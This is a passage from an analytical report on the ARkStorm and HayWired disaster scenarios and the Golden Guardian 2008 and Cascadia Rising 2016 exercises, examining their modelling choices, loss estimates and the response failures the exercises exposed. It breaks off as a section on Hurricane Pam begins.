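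9 days (19–27 January 1969) + 1 day of stalling + 13 days (8–20 February 1986) = 23 days

ARkStorm joins two real storms, so a critic can mainly dispute the join and the extra day. If it had multiplied the rainfall of one recorded storm instead, a critic could have called any multiplier arbitrary.

The meteorologists chose the storm of February 1986 to follow the 1969 storm. A storm at New Year 1997 had caused larger floods in northern California, but the air pressure patterns over the Pacific at the end of the 1969 storm led more naturally into those of 1986. They left only about five days between the two storms so that reservoir managers could not release enough water to make room for the second.

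In early runs of the simulation, the 1969 storm came ashore about 100 kilometres too far south and dropped too little rain on the mountains near Los Angeles. The modellers corrected this by changing how the model represented cloud droplets, though they believed the change had worked by chance. They could at least compare the result with rain gauge records. Holding the large-scale weather still for a day also failed to stall the simulated storm, so they repeated each hour of 25 January in the finished data.

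Lucy Jones, the project's chief scientist, estimated that such an event happens about once every 100 or 200 years, similar to a big San Andreas earthquake. "The model is not an extremely extreme event," she said in Bwarie's account of the launch for the USGS. Sediment off the California coast contains traces of six earlier megastorms, from the years 212 to 1605. Counting 1861–62, the average gap is about 275 years. Jones's shorter interval is plausible because the team designed ARkStorm to be smaller than the 1861–62 storms, which were probably smaller than the earlier ones, but seven events are too few to be sure.

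### From rain to floods

A second model calculated how much of the rain would run off the land instead of soaking in or evaporating. To find out how unusual this runoff was, the team ran the same model on the weather of 1916 to 2003, took the largest runoff of each year at each point on the map, and fitted a standard statistical curve to the results. ARkStorm's runoff has a return period of 10 to 1,000 years, depending on the place. A 100-year return period means that runoff at least that large has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year. The 1,000-year values are the least certain, because the team had to extend the curve far beyond the 87 simulated years.

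The next step was to work out where the water would go, but the team had no suitable model. No river-flow model covered the whole state, and the existing local ones could not exchange data or simulate a levee break, which changes the water's route. The team had neither the time nor the money to build a new one.

The team used FEMA's flood insurance maps as a substitute. These show the areas that 100-year and 500-year floods would cover. Where ARkStorm's runoff had a return period of roughly 250 to 1,000 years, the team assumed water would fill the whole 500-year area. Where the return period was between 25 and 250 years, they assumed water would fill 10 to 30 per cent of the 100-year area, usually the part nearest the river. FEMA staff used their knowledge of local flood defences to help decide which part. A panel then estimated how deep the water would be and how long it would stay.

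Porter and colleagues concede that some readers will find parts of the flood map arbitrary, but say it was the best approximation available. Other experts objected to the flooding shown in Sacramento and in the Delta, the low-lying islands where the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers meet. The team called the objections valid but "not compelling enough" to invalidate the map, and did not publish the details. An emergency manager in Sacramento therefore cannot tell from the ARkStorm report whether the experts thought the water too deep or too shallow. The ShakeOut team, by contrast, printed both sides' figures in its dispute over high-rises.

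There was even less evidence on landslides. The California Geological Survey and the USGS made the first statewide maps of where slopes are likely to fail, but they had few records of what landslides cost, so they projected the damage in Los Angeles from the 1978 storms across the state. When they checked the projection against a 1982 storm, actual damage was more than three times the projected amount in Santa Cruz County but only 5 per cent of it in Sonoma County. The 1982 storm was a much rarer event in Santa Cruz, as ARkStorm would be, so they tripled the projection. The final estimate is tens of thousands of landslides and about $3 billion in direct damage.

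### What the utilities expected

For roads, electricity, water and sewers, the team relied on the people who run them. It held 12 half-day panels around the state in January and February 2010. It sent 229 invitations, and about 85 people came. Each panel spent 90 minutes hearing about the storm and earlier panels' findings, then two and a half hours discussing what would break and how long repairs would take.

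The team had considered the Delphi method, a formal way to collect expert opinion that stops a few confident people from dominating. But they decided that it would take too long and put off the participants, and that a trained moderator could draw out the quieter ones. They accepted that their approach "may lack scientific rigor", but it also helped them get utilities talking about their own weaknesses, which was another of their aims.

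A more serious gap was that Pacific Gas and Electric, the main electricity company in northern and central California, did not take part. The team filled the gap with information from other utilities and newspaper reports of storm damage in 1986 and 1997. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario would have been more accurate with the company's help, and call for the company to make its own assessment.

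They turned the judgements about power into a formula:

share of customers with power after t days = 1 − C × e^(−rt)

Here C is the share of customers who lose power at first and r is the speed of repair. For counties with the strongest winds, the team generally assumed that 75 per cent of customers would lose power (C = 0.75), and it set r at 0.25. After a week the formula gives 1 − 0.75 × e^(−1.75), or about 87 per cent of customers with power, and after four weeks almost everyone has it. The team chose the constants to fit its assumption that 90 per cent of customers would have power within a week, and did not calculate them from how fast crews can work. It found support in one utility's confidential study, which readers cannot check.

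Flooding could cause longer outages than wind. Large transformers are custom-made and can take six months or more to replace. A substation can usually run with one transformer out of action, but a flood can ruin several at once. In the scenario, a quarter of customers in Sacramento County lose power, and most of them are still without it more than two weeks later.

The panels disagreed about sewage works. One thought that if staff switched off electrical equipment before the water arrived, they could dry and restart it within a day of the flood receding. Another expected silt to ruin the equipment, which might then take three to six months to replace. The team settled on four weeks, described this as "perhaps optimistically" chosen, and added that the assumption needed checking. A planner can see from this which question to put to the local sewage works.

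The panels also found connections between services that a map of flooded areas would not show. Many of the chemicals used to treat water in the Sacramento area arrive by truck on Interstate 80, which the storm would cut, so a treatment plant on dry ground could still run out of them. Closing the breaches in the Delta levees would take 440 days, mainly because quarries can produce rock only so fast, and pumping the last island dry would take until day 580.

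Porter and colleagues warn that the estimated road repair times may be too short, because the panels did not fully account for everyone needing the same crews and equipment. The panels also left out the needs of evacuation, which could involve 1.5 million people.

### The cost of the storm

The report's summary table gives these costs for repair and relocation.

| Loss | Billions of 2007 dollars | Main basis |
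|---|---|---|
| Flood damage to buildings | 195.0 | HAZUS formulas applied to the flood map |
| Flood damage to contents | 103.0 | HAZUS result, cut by half |
| Relocation | 39.0 | HAZUS formulas |
| Wind damage to buildings | 5.6 | HAZUS formulas for Florida, adjusted |
| Farms | 3.6 | Flood map and assumptions about crops and livestock |
| Water, sewers, power and telecommunications | 4.4 | Panels, a consultant and the team's estimates |
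| Roads | 2.5 | Past landslide repair costs |
| Delta levees and pumping | 0.5 | Earlier levee risk study |
| **Total** | **353.6** | |

Porter and colleagues raise their estimate of the direct loss to nearly $400 billion because builders and suppliers charge more after a large disaster. They add about $325 billion for business interruption, for a total of $725 billion. Insurance would cover only $20 billion to $30 billion.

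Flooded buildings and their contents account for more than four-fifths of the losses in the table. The largest loss therefore depends on the flood map, which the team had been unable to model. The team also had to use judgement in the loss formulas. The first HAZUS estimate of damage to contents was about as high as the estimate for buildings, which the team found hard to believe. They looked up 485 flood insurance claims, in which contents came to about 60 cents for each dollar of building damage, and "somewhat arbitrarily" halved the HAZUS estimate for contents.

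The team then tried two checks on the total. Hurricane Katrina caused roughly $54,000 to $81,000 in property damage for each person in the flooded parts of New Orleans. Multiplying that by the 6.5 million people in ARkStorm's flooded areas gives about $350 billion to $530 billion, a range that includes the team's estimate. But the calculation uses the same flood map to count the people, so it cannot reveal a mistake in the map.

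In the second check, an insurance expert expected about $200 billion in building losses, while the team had estimated $300 billion for buildings and contents. The team replied that the expert had assumed an average claim of $20,000, while the 485 claims averaged about $28,000. With that correction, the expert's figure rises to $280 billion. Porter and colleagues still took the difference as a sign that the method needed testing against losses from real floods.

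Business interruption losses are less certain than the headline figure implies, because the report puts them at $327 billion in its text but at $627 billion, after removing double counting, in its summary table. With the larger figure, the storm would cost about $1 trillion in total. The report defends only the ranking and rough scale of the losses, in which flooded buildings cause the most and failed utilities, especially water, the second most. A later study, *Economic consequence analysis of the Arkstorm scenario* (2015), also found that flooded buildings dominated the economic losses after five years.

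A loss estimate based only on physical damage would miss most of the economic harm from utility failures. In the summary table, repairs to water, sewer, power and telecommunications systems cost $4.4 billion, while the outages cause about $105 billion in lost business, before any correction for overlap.

### The Tahoe version and ARkStorm 2.0

The statewide ARkStorm scenario was of limited use to the towns around Lake Tahoe and on the eastern side of the Sierra Nevada, where mountains isolate communities and much of the land is undeveloped. In 2013 and 2014, researchers produced a more detailed local version. They presented it to more than 300 people from local agencies, emergency services and communities at six meetings, each on a different area or type of impact. Damage to the natural environment was more prominent than in the original scenario. Participants worried about the lake's water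 quality, the spread of invasive species, and storms that follow wildfires.

*ARkStorm@Tahoe* (McCarthy, Dettinger and colleagues, 2014) reports that participants in the meetings and an 18-question survey consistently expected transport, communications, and electricity, along with the fuel for backup generators, to fail first. These failures would slow the emergency response to everything else. The organisers used these findings to write a tabletop exercise, which more than 120 people attended in March 2014.

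Three years later the region had an extreme winter. The Desert Research Institute (DRI) in Nevada, which helped to run the project, says participants had by then improved communication between sectors. They also placed equipment, staff and fuel in advance to keep services running through power cuts. The meetings had pointed to these remedies, so a connection is likely. But the evidence comes from the organisers and participants. Many participants also remembered the 1997 floods, so some might have prepared anyway.

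DRI's *ARkStorm@SierraFront 2.0* describes a second round for the same region, using a new statewide scenario called ARkStorm 2.0. Like the first, the new scenario is a series of atmospheric rivers over about a month, but researchers generated it from climate model projections instead of joining recorded storms. DRI says it returned to the subject because the region had damaging winters in 2017 and 2023, its population is growing quickly, and flood losses could plausibly be four times their 1990 level by 2090 as the climate warms.

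The original team deliberately left the temperatures of its historical storms unchanged so that the scenario wouldn't seem exaggerated. That choice becomes harder to justify as the climate warms beyond that of 1969 and 1986, because a warmer storm can drop rain on mountains that would once have received snow, and rain runs off at once. But ARkStorm 2.0 is harder to defend to a sceptic in one respect, because its storm comes from a climate model, whereas both halves of the original storm really happened.

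Local planners also have better tools for the step the first team found hardest. DRI lists a preliminary study that runs the new storm through a hydrological model of the Truckee, Sacramento and San Joaquin river basins. The Sierra Front project will combine new flood data with the views of local people to identify who and what would be flooded.

### HayWired and its aftershocks

In HayWired, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake starts beneath Oakland at 4:18 p.m. on 18 April 2018 and breaks 83 kilometres of the Hayward Fault. The fault runs along the eastern side of San Francisco Bay and may be the most built-up active fault in the United States. Sixteen aftershocks of magnitude 5 or more follow over two years, up to 50 kilometres from the fault. Several shake nearby places harder than the first earthquake did, so a town that has started its repairs may have to begin again.

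The first earthquake in HayWired kills about 800 people, and the fires that follow could kill hundreds more. Property damage comes to about $74 billion. More than 22,000 people need rescuing from stalled lifts, and 2,400 from collapsed buildings. *Overview of the HayWired Scenario Societal-Consequences Volume* (Wein, 2021) explains that the name was chosen partly to draw attention to society's dependence on wired and wireless communications. Telecommunications was a minor subject in ShakeOut and ARkStorm, but HayWired has a 94-page chapter on it.

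### How a power cut becomes a telephone outage

Telephone and internet service is harder to study than water or electricity, because several competing companies provide it over networks that keep changing. The team talked to industry experts, studied recent disasters, and mapped exchanges, data centres, mobile phone sites and cables against the expected shaking, ground failure and fire. They then built a simple model to estimate how much of each county's demand for calls and data its networks could meet.

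Alameda County, which includes Oakland, is the worked example in Wein's overview. Three things go wrong there at once:

- Damage halves the capacity of the networks.
- More than 75 per cent of electricity customers lose power.
- Demand rises tenfold as people try to reach each other.

If telecommunications equipment depends entirely on mains power, the networks can meet only 7 per cent of demand just after the earthquake. The overview does not give the formula for this figure, and multiplying the three effects would give about 1 per cent, so checking it requires the detailed chapter. The USGS has published the resulting curves in *Voice and data telecommunications restoration curves for 17 counties*.

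The team then added remedies one at a time. In the first improved case, 90 per cent of the equipment has working backup power, from batteries that last less than a day and generators that run for up to three days. Next, crews bring fuel and portable equipment to the failed sites, which takes two to seven days in Alameda County. Finally, users cut their demand by 10 per cent. A site that the earthquake did not damage could still lose service for four days if its generator runs out of fuel on day three and the fuel truck arrives on day seven.

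The USGS found that power cuts disable more equipment than physical damage does, so an operator who had strengthened every mast would still lose much of the network. Shortages of fuel and skilled workers, along with inaccessible sites, could stretch restoration from days to weeks. Aftershocks make the outages worse because unmaintained batteries wear out with repeated use.

Restoring power also depends on telephones. ARkStorm's power panels had pointed out that electricity companies need them to learn about damage and to direct their crews. HayWired put numbers on how power outages affect telephone service, but its curves start from an assumed timetable for the return of power, so they do not show a telephone failure delaying that return.

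*The HayWired Scenario* (Wein, Witkowski and colleagues, 2021) lists other weaknesses, including how little data there is on how telecommunications equipment is built and how easily it breaks. The team responded by publishing several cases instead of one. A planner who distrusts the 7 per cent figure can still compare how much backup power, fuel and restraint by users would each help, because that comparison depends less on the exact starting figure.

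### Lifelines in the same place

Systems can also fail together because they are close together. For HayWired, researchers mapped five lifelines (transport, water and sewage, oil and gas, electricity, and telecommunications) and laid them over a combined map of the earthquake's hazards. Hundreds of roads and fibre-optic cables cross the fault or could shift as the fault keeps creeping after the earthquake. Where the ground may liquefy, oil and gas pipelines run beside and across roads, railways and cables, so one broken pipe could stop repairs to several other systems.

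The map led to the conclusion that the safest way out of the East Bay in HayWired may be west across the bay, because the ruptured fault and landslides threaten the roads to the east. This is surprising because the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake damaged the Bay Bridge, so people might expect the bridges to be the weak point.

This exposure study identifies what lies in dangerous ground but does not predict that each item will break. The team collected repair-time estimates from service providers and other studies.

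| Service | Estimated time to restore |
|---|---|
| Voice and data | Days to weeks |
| Electricity | Days to about a month |
| Water in Alameda County | Six weeks on average, up to six months |
| Gas | Months |
| Commuter rail stations and yards between Oakland and Fremont | A few years |

The providers differed in how well they could account for several hazards or for each other's failures. Wein therefore warns that fires, aftershocks and interactions that nobody considered could lengthen every estimate. She offers the results as a starting point for utilities and governments to plan together, and as a way to choose places where one exercise could test several organisations. Like ShakeOut, HayWired describes only one of many possible earthquakes, and Wein presents it as a case study of what a large one does to a modern city.

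Some findings suggest specific improvements. East Bay residents would lose water for half as long if the local utility finished replacing its old, brittle pipes before the earthquake. The San Jose Water Company would have less damage but depends more on electricity. A plan for emergency fuel would cut its loss of service by about a quarter.

Water failures also hamper firefighting. The scenario includes about 400 large fires, which could burn as much floor space as 52,000 houses while many hydrants are dry. After Bay Area fire agencies reviewed that estimate, crews held the first joint exercise of their portable water supply systems.

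## What emergency managers learned from Golden Guardian 2008 and Cascadia Rising 2016

The ShakeOut team released its earthquake scenario in May 2008 at a planning conference for Golden Guardian, California's annual disaster exercise. The planners had six months to turn it into events that fire crews, hospitals and city officials could respond to. Eight years later, emergency managers in the Pacific Northwest held a larger exercise, Cascadia Rising, on a magnitude 9 earthquake and tsunami. Both exercises exposed weaknesses in the response, but some of their planners' choices hid other weaknesses.

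### From a 300-page report to an exercise

Many planners found the ShakeOut scenario hard to use. *Research for Stakeholders* (2008), a conference paper about the handover, describes planners "daunted" by a 300-page report with 12 supplementary studies and 10 appendices. They had trouble extracting the details they needed and turning them into simple events for players.

No exercise can reproduce a whole earthquake. A good one covers a few capabilities, so that evaluators can measure performance and staff can learn without being overwhelmed. The planners therefore chose from the scenario the damage that mattered most in their own areas. In San Bernardino County, according to Government Technology's *California Braces for Fires, Landslides, Chemical Spills and Deaths*, that included severed roads, pipes and cables at Cajon Pass, a derailed 50-car train, and hospitals working at a quarter of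 their capacity.

The scientists began with presentations and a 16-page narrative. When planners needed more, the scientists wrote descriptions of the damage in particular places, short summaries, and annotated lists of situations to consider. Some planners wanted realistic damage beyond what the scenario specified, and others asked whether their own ideas were plausible. The scientists helped them adjust the findings where possible and explained why certain results could not change.

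The 2005 Golden Guardian exercise simulated about 550 casualties, too few to strain hospitals and ambulance services enough to show where they would fail. The California Bureau of State Audits found that this "lacked sufficient realism", because official estimates for a moderate-sized emergency ran from 250 to 10,000 casualties. One participant told the auditors that the exercise had tested medical help from a source that nobody would use in an actual emergency. The director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services blamed "unfocused objectives", among other things, and passed on complaints from local participants that the exercise was confusing and frustrating.

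The next year's exercise had 20,000 injured people who needed hospital beds and another 72,000 whom crews treated at the scene. More than 100 hospitals took part. Larger casualty numbers put more strain on hospitals but aren't necessarily more realistic. ShakeOut's figure of about 50,000 people needing emergency room treatment was more useful to a sceptical hospital manager, who could trace it to estimates of building damage and fire. In February 2008, three months before ShakeOut's release, the auditors noted that the Office of Emergency Services still hadn't responded to their recommendation on realism.

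### Golden Guardian 2008

The exercise began at 10 a.m. on 13 November 2008, when the fault breaks in the scenario, and ran until 18 November. More than 5,000 people from dozens of government agencies and private organisations took part, according to *SeismicWaves* (2009), the newsletter of the federal earthquake programme, NEHRP. The much larger public drill, in which people practised taking cover, was held separately that morning.

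Planners had formed a working group for each main objective. The lifelines group included the telephone company Verizon, water companies, the highway patrol and the state transport department. Denise Benson, who directed emergency services in San Bernardino County and had worked on the exercise for 14 months, told Government Technology that nothing compared to the value of these networks of contacts. By her account, some of the benefit came from the planning, before the exercise began.

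In the first phase, staff in city, county and state emergency centres responded to the earthquake while crews carried out dozens of field exercises. Larry Collins, a captain in the Los Angeles County Fire Department, described several of them in Fire Engineering's *The Shakeout San Andreas Earthquake Scenario*. Officials in Azusa had to evacuate the area below a failing dam and move the city's emergency centre. In Whittier, both large hospitals were out of service, so crews had to take the injured to collection points and field hospitals. At a training centre north of Los Angeles, dispatchers sent six rescuers to several collapsed buildings at once. Before the other 23 members of their team arrived, the six had to work out how much help they needed.

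One simulated event was a series of 30-foot tsunamis hitting Catalina Island. ShakeOut's earthquake happens on land, and Collins doesn't explain what would cause the waves. Local planners had good reasons to add events that suited their own training, but players couldn't assume that every event was based on ShakeOut's science.

In the second phase, officials discussed conditions 30 to 180 days after the earthquake, including shelter, supplies, management of the dead and economic recovery. Because this phase was a discussion, it could not show whether a county could house people for six months.

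Collins recorded these lessons for the fire service, among others:

- Departments need strategies for fires that spread from block to block, including the use of aircraft over cities, about which fire experts may disagree strongly.
- They should assume that hydrants will fail over a wide area, and practise drawing water from lakes, rivers and the ocean.
- They need communications plans for when most or all of the normal channels are down.
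- All firefighters in earthquake country need up-to-date training in searching collapsed buildings.
- Crews must assess and report damage quickly and accurately.

He also warned that crews have to survive the earthquake themselves. Some fire stations in Los Angeles County have rubber marks at waist height on their walls, where fire engines bounced during earlier earthquakes. With a few seconds' warning, firefighters could open the station doors before the shaking jammed them shut.

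Most of these lessons are recommendations rather than observations of what went wrong during the exercise. A fire chief could have drawn several of them from ShakeOut's estimates of 1,600 fires and tens of thousands of broken pipes, without holding an exercise. Collins wrote before the participating agencies had finished their after-action reports, and he called exercises "somewhat hollow" without such a record. He also asked departments to use future exercises to test their strategies for large urban fires and their ability to search collapsed buildings, so the 2008 exercise evidently hadn't settled either question.

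The evidence on the public's response is more specific, though it concerns attention more than readiness. A magnitude 4.7 earthquake near the scenario's epicentre in March 2009 led to hundreds of news reports and public inquiries. The USGS had received no inquiries after a similar earthquake in 2001. NEHRP also reports that one home improvement chain sold 260 per cent more earthquake safety supplies in southern California in November 2008 than a year earlier.

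### The fires that night

Before the exercise, Henry Renteria, the director of the Office of Emergency Services, said that the weather after an earthquake kept him awake at night. He feared the strong, dry Santa Ana winds most. ShakeOut assumed a light breeze and left out wildfires in the hills.

Hours after the first round of exercises ended, a wind-driven fire broke out in Montecito, near Santa Barbara, and burned 200 homes. Two more fires followed on 14 and 15 November and destroyed over 800 homes in and around Los Angeles. Firefighters faced many of the problems they had just rehearsed. Hydrants lost pressure, so firefighters had to find other sources of water. Flames spread from house to house, and several places needed the same crews at once.

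Collins writes that the fires required thousands of firefighters and nearly all available resources, and about 1,000 homes still burned. In the ShakeOut scenario, fires would burn the equivalent of 133,000 houses while crews were also searching collapsed buildings and struggling with blocked roads. Collins also notes that firefighters saved whole neighbourhoods in extreme weather with methods they had used for years. The real fires don't show whether the exercise improved the response, because they started before anyone could have acted on its lessons.

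### Scientists in the control room

In May 2015 the federal government and California based a national exercise on ShakeOut. USGS's *ShakeOut Scenario Used For 2015 Capstone National Level Exercise* describes how scientists briefed the planners and supplied plausible injects before and during play. Ken Hudnut, a USGS earthquake scientist, worked in the Master Control Cell, where he gave maps and other data to the controllers running the exercise. Dale Cox, the manager of the USGS project that had produced ShakeOut, spent the exercise at the state operations centre in Sacramento.

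Planners can ask scientists months ahead whether a scenario is realistic, but controllers also improvise when players do something unexpected. With a scientist in the room, controllers could check whether a new event was realistic before releasing it. The USGS account describes the scientists' work but doesn't report results for the players.

### The design of Cascadia Rising

The Cascadia Subduction Zone is a 700-mile fault off the Pacific coast, from Vancouver Island to northern California, where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. It breaks every 300 to 500 years on average and last broke in 1700. In the exercise, the whole fault broke at 8 a.m. on 7 June 2016, and the first tsunami wave reached the coast about half an hour later.

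The designers of Cascadia Rising started with a 2011 federal study of the damage a Cascadia earthquake would do to infrastructure. Western Washington University's Resilience Institute and a working group turned it into a scenario with 14,100 deaths and 24,000 injuries. The Washington National Guard notes that the designers modified the study to suit the participants' training objectives. In Oregon, local planners then wrote "ground truth" documents describing the damage in their own areas. Oregon's emergency managers found this laborious, and the results often conflicted, but they still thought the method was worth keeping to help towns assess their own risks.

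Oregon and Washington asked their local, state and tribal governments what the exercise should test, and both surveys produced the same six priorities: communications, health care, mass care (shelter, food and water), damage assessment, transport, and coordination. More than 20,000 people took part in the four-day exercise, from 53 counties, 18 tribes, three states, the federal government, the military and private companies. Most worked in emergency centres and only simulated the movement of crews and supplies, but in a linked exercise about 2,700 National Guard members did deploy around Washington state.

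### Waiting for requests

In an ordinary American disaster, higher levels of government send help when lower levels ask for it. A town that runs out of supplies asks its county, which asks the state, which asks the federal government. Emergency managers call this a "pull" system. It works for floods and winter storms, when the telephones usually still work and most of the region is undamaged.

After a Cascadia earthquake, the places in greatest need may be unable to ask for help. According to FEMA's *Cascadia Rising 2016 Exercise Joint Multi-State After-Action Report* (2016), staff in several emergency centres didn't know how to proceed when no requests came in during the exercise. The Oregon Office of Emergency Management's *Cascadia Rising 2016 Exercise State of Oregon After-Action Report* (2017) describes how the state's centre lost significant time waiting for damaged areas to confirm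 what had happened to them.

The alternative is a "push" system, in which governments send supplies to where they expect people to need them. Under some federal and state plans, staff were already supposed to act on scientific models of the damage instead of waiting for assessments. Washington's planners had also anticipated the problem and adjusted their procedures before the exercise. But FEMA found that staff mostly didn't act on the models, because they kept to their checklists and standard procedures.

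Paperwork caused further delays. Leaders repeatedly gave verbal permission to move supplies, but the ordering process had no way to accept a verbal order. When staff tried to send life-saving equipment first and finish the forms later, colleagues told them nothing could move without the forms. Some governments had to enter a request in their own system and reject it there before they could send it to an agency that had the supplies. Many computer systems were incompatible, so staff retyped requests from one into another.

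Nobody had decided who would get scarce supplies first. Hospitals, fire departments and shelters all needed water, and in several places each organisation assumed it would have the highest priority. Before the exercise, some communities had discussed how to share food, water and fuel but hadn't written down what they agreed.

FEMA traced much of this to inadequate plans and too few staff. Several local governments had no plan for a catastrophe, and some had never opened their emergency centre before. In many places, one person handled emergency management, sometimes on top of other duties. Yet 63 per cent of respondents to a survey after the exercise agreed that existing plans and training had prepared them adequately for it. Only 593 people responded, about 3 per cent of participants, so the figure may not be typical. It is still a reason not to rely on participants' own ratings when judging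 an organisation's readiness.

Washington also discovered a legal obstacle. After storms in 2007, the legislature had listed the laws a governor could suspend in an emergency, and state lawyers concluded that the governor could suspend no others. During the exercise, the health department therefore struggled to define an acceptable standard of medical care for when hospitals were overwhelmed. The Washington Military Department's *2016 Cascadia Rising Exercise After-action Report* (2017) recommends changing the law.

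### Radios, maps and helicopters

Oregon cut off normal communications for the first four hours of Cascadia Rising. Many organisations found that their contact lists were wrong or inaccessible, and some amateur radio teams didn't know which frequencies to use. Elsewhere, staff with satellite phones had to leave the building to get a signal.

Amateur radio was one of the successes, and FEMA describes it as a critical backup. But the Oregon Office of Emergency Management found it too slow for the number of messages a disaster of this size would produce. It can still be a useful backup, because volunteers with radios can keep two emergency centres in touch even if they can't pass on thousands of requests for supplies.

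Messages to the public didn't keep up with events. Several days into the scenario, some emergency centres were still telling people to "Drop, Cover, and Hold On", when survivors needed to know where to find water and shelter. The few centres that sent messages by other routes couldn't confirm that the intended audience received them.

Once information did get through, there was too much of it. Staff gathered facts without knowing which ones their leaders needed, and FEMA called the emergency centres "data rich" but "information poor". Twenty-eight organisations added 368 features to Oregon's shared map, and many contributors gave neither a name nor a source.

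The most serious information gap may have been about electricity. Only two of Washington's 64 electricity providers were connected to the state's system for tracking the energy supply. State staff had to telephone the rest, which took time and didn't always work, and after an actual earthquake many of the telephones would be out too.

Transport planners relied too heavily on helicopters. They didn't discuss boats until several days into the exercise, even though the worst road damage would be on the coast. Washington's transport department didn't receive clear instructions on which roads to open first until the end of the second day, and its deputy secretary eventually chose the main routes without them. In another case, supplies and aircraft were both available, but the supplies didn't move because nobody from transport was involved in the decision.

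The most successful parts of the exercise depended on staff from different agencies already knowing each other. They had met at workshops and drills during two years of preparation, and FEMA credits those relationships with faster decisions during the exercise. Washington also set up a task force on food and shelter partway through, and found it so useful that it wanted to make it permanent. But several such improvised groups took staff away from other jobs.

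### What the exercise could not test

The Washington National Guard reviewed the exercise's design separately, in an appendix to the Washington Military Department report, and explained that the participants wanted different timetables.

| Organisation | Preferred length | Preferred hours |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA's north-western region | 5 days | Normal working hours, Monday to Friday |
| Washington's emergency management division | 4 days | Normal working hours, Tuesday to Friday |
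| Washington National Guard | 7–8 days | One 12-hour shift a day |
| Defense Department | 10–12 days | 12- or 24-hour shifts, with a jump forward in time |

The main exercise lasted only four days, so to save time the Guard had its units assembled or already in position when the earthquake struck. In a real earthquake, Guard members would first have to cope with the disaster themselves and then report to the nearest armoury, which might not be their own. Commanders would have to form units from whoever arrived. Participants hardly rehearsed any of this, and the Guard's reviewers called the result an "irresponsible message" because it could lead people to expect help too soon.

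The planners also wrote too few requests for federal troops, so the military participants had less to do than they would in a real disaster. The exercise's figures for personnel and supplies were far lower than a real earthquake would produce. Some players discussed faults in the exercise instead of the earthquake.

Another error concerned Portland's international airport, where federal and military aid might be expected to land. On the last day, a report in the exercise described the airport as open, although this was highly unlikely according to the ground truth document. The contradiction confused the people planning flights. An expert in the control room, like the one in California the year before, might have caught the mistake.

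In Oregon's exercise, the communications failure lasted only four hours. Later, agencies that didn't know where to send medical supplies phoned local emergency managers to find out, but the state's evaluators doubted that this would be possible in a real disaster. The deliveries therefore succeeded partly because agencies could use telephones that a real earthquake could disable.

Some problems never appeared in the main exercise in June because the planners had already found them. In an earlier communications rehearsal, they discovered serious faults in long-distance radio links and arranged alternatives. That was sensible preparation, but it means the June exercise tested a network they had recently checked and supplemented.

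Cascadia Rising concentrated on the first days of the response and left out long-term recovery, which Golden Guardian had at least covered in discussions. The Washington Military Department concluded that the exercise had "confirmed" that help could take several weeks to reach isolated communities. Four days of play can't confirm that estimate, because the scenario specified the damage to the roads. The exercise could show that the players had no ready way around the damage, but the estimate of several weeks needs support from studies of bridges, roads and repair crews.

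### What changed afterwards

The clearest change was in the advice to the public. Emergency planners had told families to keep three days' worth of food, water and first aid supplies. NWPB (2017), a public broadcaster, reported that planners now recommended two weeks' worth for people in western Washington and Oregon. The new advice began to appear before the states had finished their reviews, so the exercise may have reinforced a change already under way. Changing the advice is also much cheaper than strengthening bridges, and it doesn't ensure that families buy the supplies.

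In January 2017, Washington's governor, Jay Inslee, set up a group of state agency directors to recommend ways to make the state less vulnerable to earthquakes. In 2011, a state committee had published a 50-year programme for doing this, but by 2016 the state had carried out none of its recommendations. Dennis Mileti, who helped to write ShakeOut's section on emergency response, had warned in 2008 that politicians usually act after disasters rather than before them. He told Government Technology that a review of more than 200 seismic safety laws and ordinances had found that 99 per cent were passed within three months after an earthquake.

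Washington State's own assessment became milder before publication. Doughton and Gilbert's *Washington state's plan for megaquake 'grossly inadequate,' review finds* reported that a draft called the state's plans "grossly inadequate" and warned of a humanitarian disaster within 10 days. The published version calls the state's planning "not adequate" for catastrophes and predicts "large humanitarian impacts" unless the response is timely and effective. The substance is similar, but the published version omits the 10-day figure, which gave officials some idea of how quickly help would have to come.

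The joint federal report contains no recommendations and doesn't identify which local governments had which problems. FEMA explains that it would have been unreasonable to tell so many governments how to spend their time and money, so it left each to write its own improvement plan. Residents therefore can't learn from the report whether their local emergency centre was one of those without a plan.

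A year to the day after Cascadia Rising began, FEMA's *Emergency Managers Announce Improvements After Cascadia Rising Exercise* (2017) said the exercise's lessons were still guiding regional strategy. Sharon Loper, then acting head of FEMA in the north-west, reported that emergency managers were developing and rehearsing plans to restore electricity, communications, fuel, water and roads.

Washington's improvement plan, revised in August 2018, pairs each finding with a corrective action but sets no deadlines. More than two years after the exercise, it still listed basic tasks as unfinished, including a full state plan for catastrophes and a decision on who would provide food and shelter when charities ran out. The National Guard's plan has columns for who is responsible and when the work is due, but in the published version they are blank for every action on coordination and damage assessment.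 An outsider therefore can't use either document to check whether the corrections are finished.

The state returned to the scenario in 2022. In 2018, Lit Dudley, who ran its exercise programme, described plans to test the response of four states, British Columbia, and the American and Canadian governments, according to Washington Emergency Management Division's *Looking at successes of Cascadia Rising*. The Washington Military Department's *Cascadia Rising Exercise Series* page includes tabletop exercises on transport and mass care, two of the weak points from 2016. Officials could use these discussions to agree on which roads to clear first. The state would need another operations-based exercise to find out whether staff would now send supplies without waiting for a request.

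## Two exercises followed by the real event: Hurricane Pam and the 2024 solar storm

The Pacific Northwest has had no great earthquake since Cascadia Rising, but the scenarios of two other American exercises can be checked against real events. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana worked through Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that floods New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later. In May 2024, officials were discussing a fictional solar storm when the largest real one in more than 20 years began.

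When a response goes badly after an exercise, the scenario may have prepared people for the wrong event, or it may have been sound but officials never finished the plans or didn't carry them out. Pam's scenario had some serious errors, but its players had foreseen many of the failures that occurred during Katrina.

### Five years to get an exercise

Parts of New Orleans lie below sea level, behind levees that keep water out but also trap any that gets over them. In September 1998, Hurricane Georges headed for Louisiana and veered away at the last moment. The next year, state officials met FEMA and the Army Corps of Engineers to ask what would have happened if it hadn't. With advice from Louisiana State University (LSU) and hurricane forecasters, they concluded that a slow-moving Category 3 storm, on a scale of five, would be catastrophic.

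*Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate committee's report on Katrina, describes the years of delay that followed. Louisiana asked FEMA for money in August 2000 and got no response. A contractor started work in 2001, but budget problems and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security kept interrupting it. When more money arrived in March 2004, the state had to spend it by the end of September.

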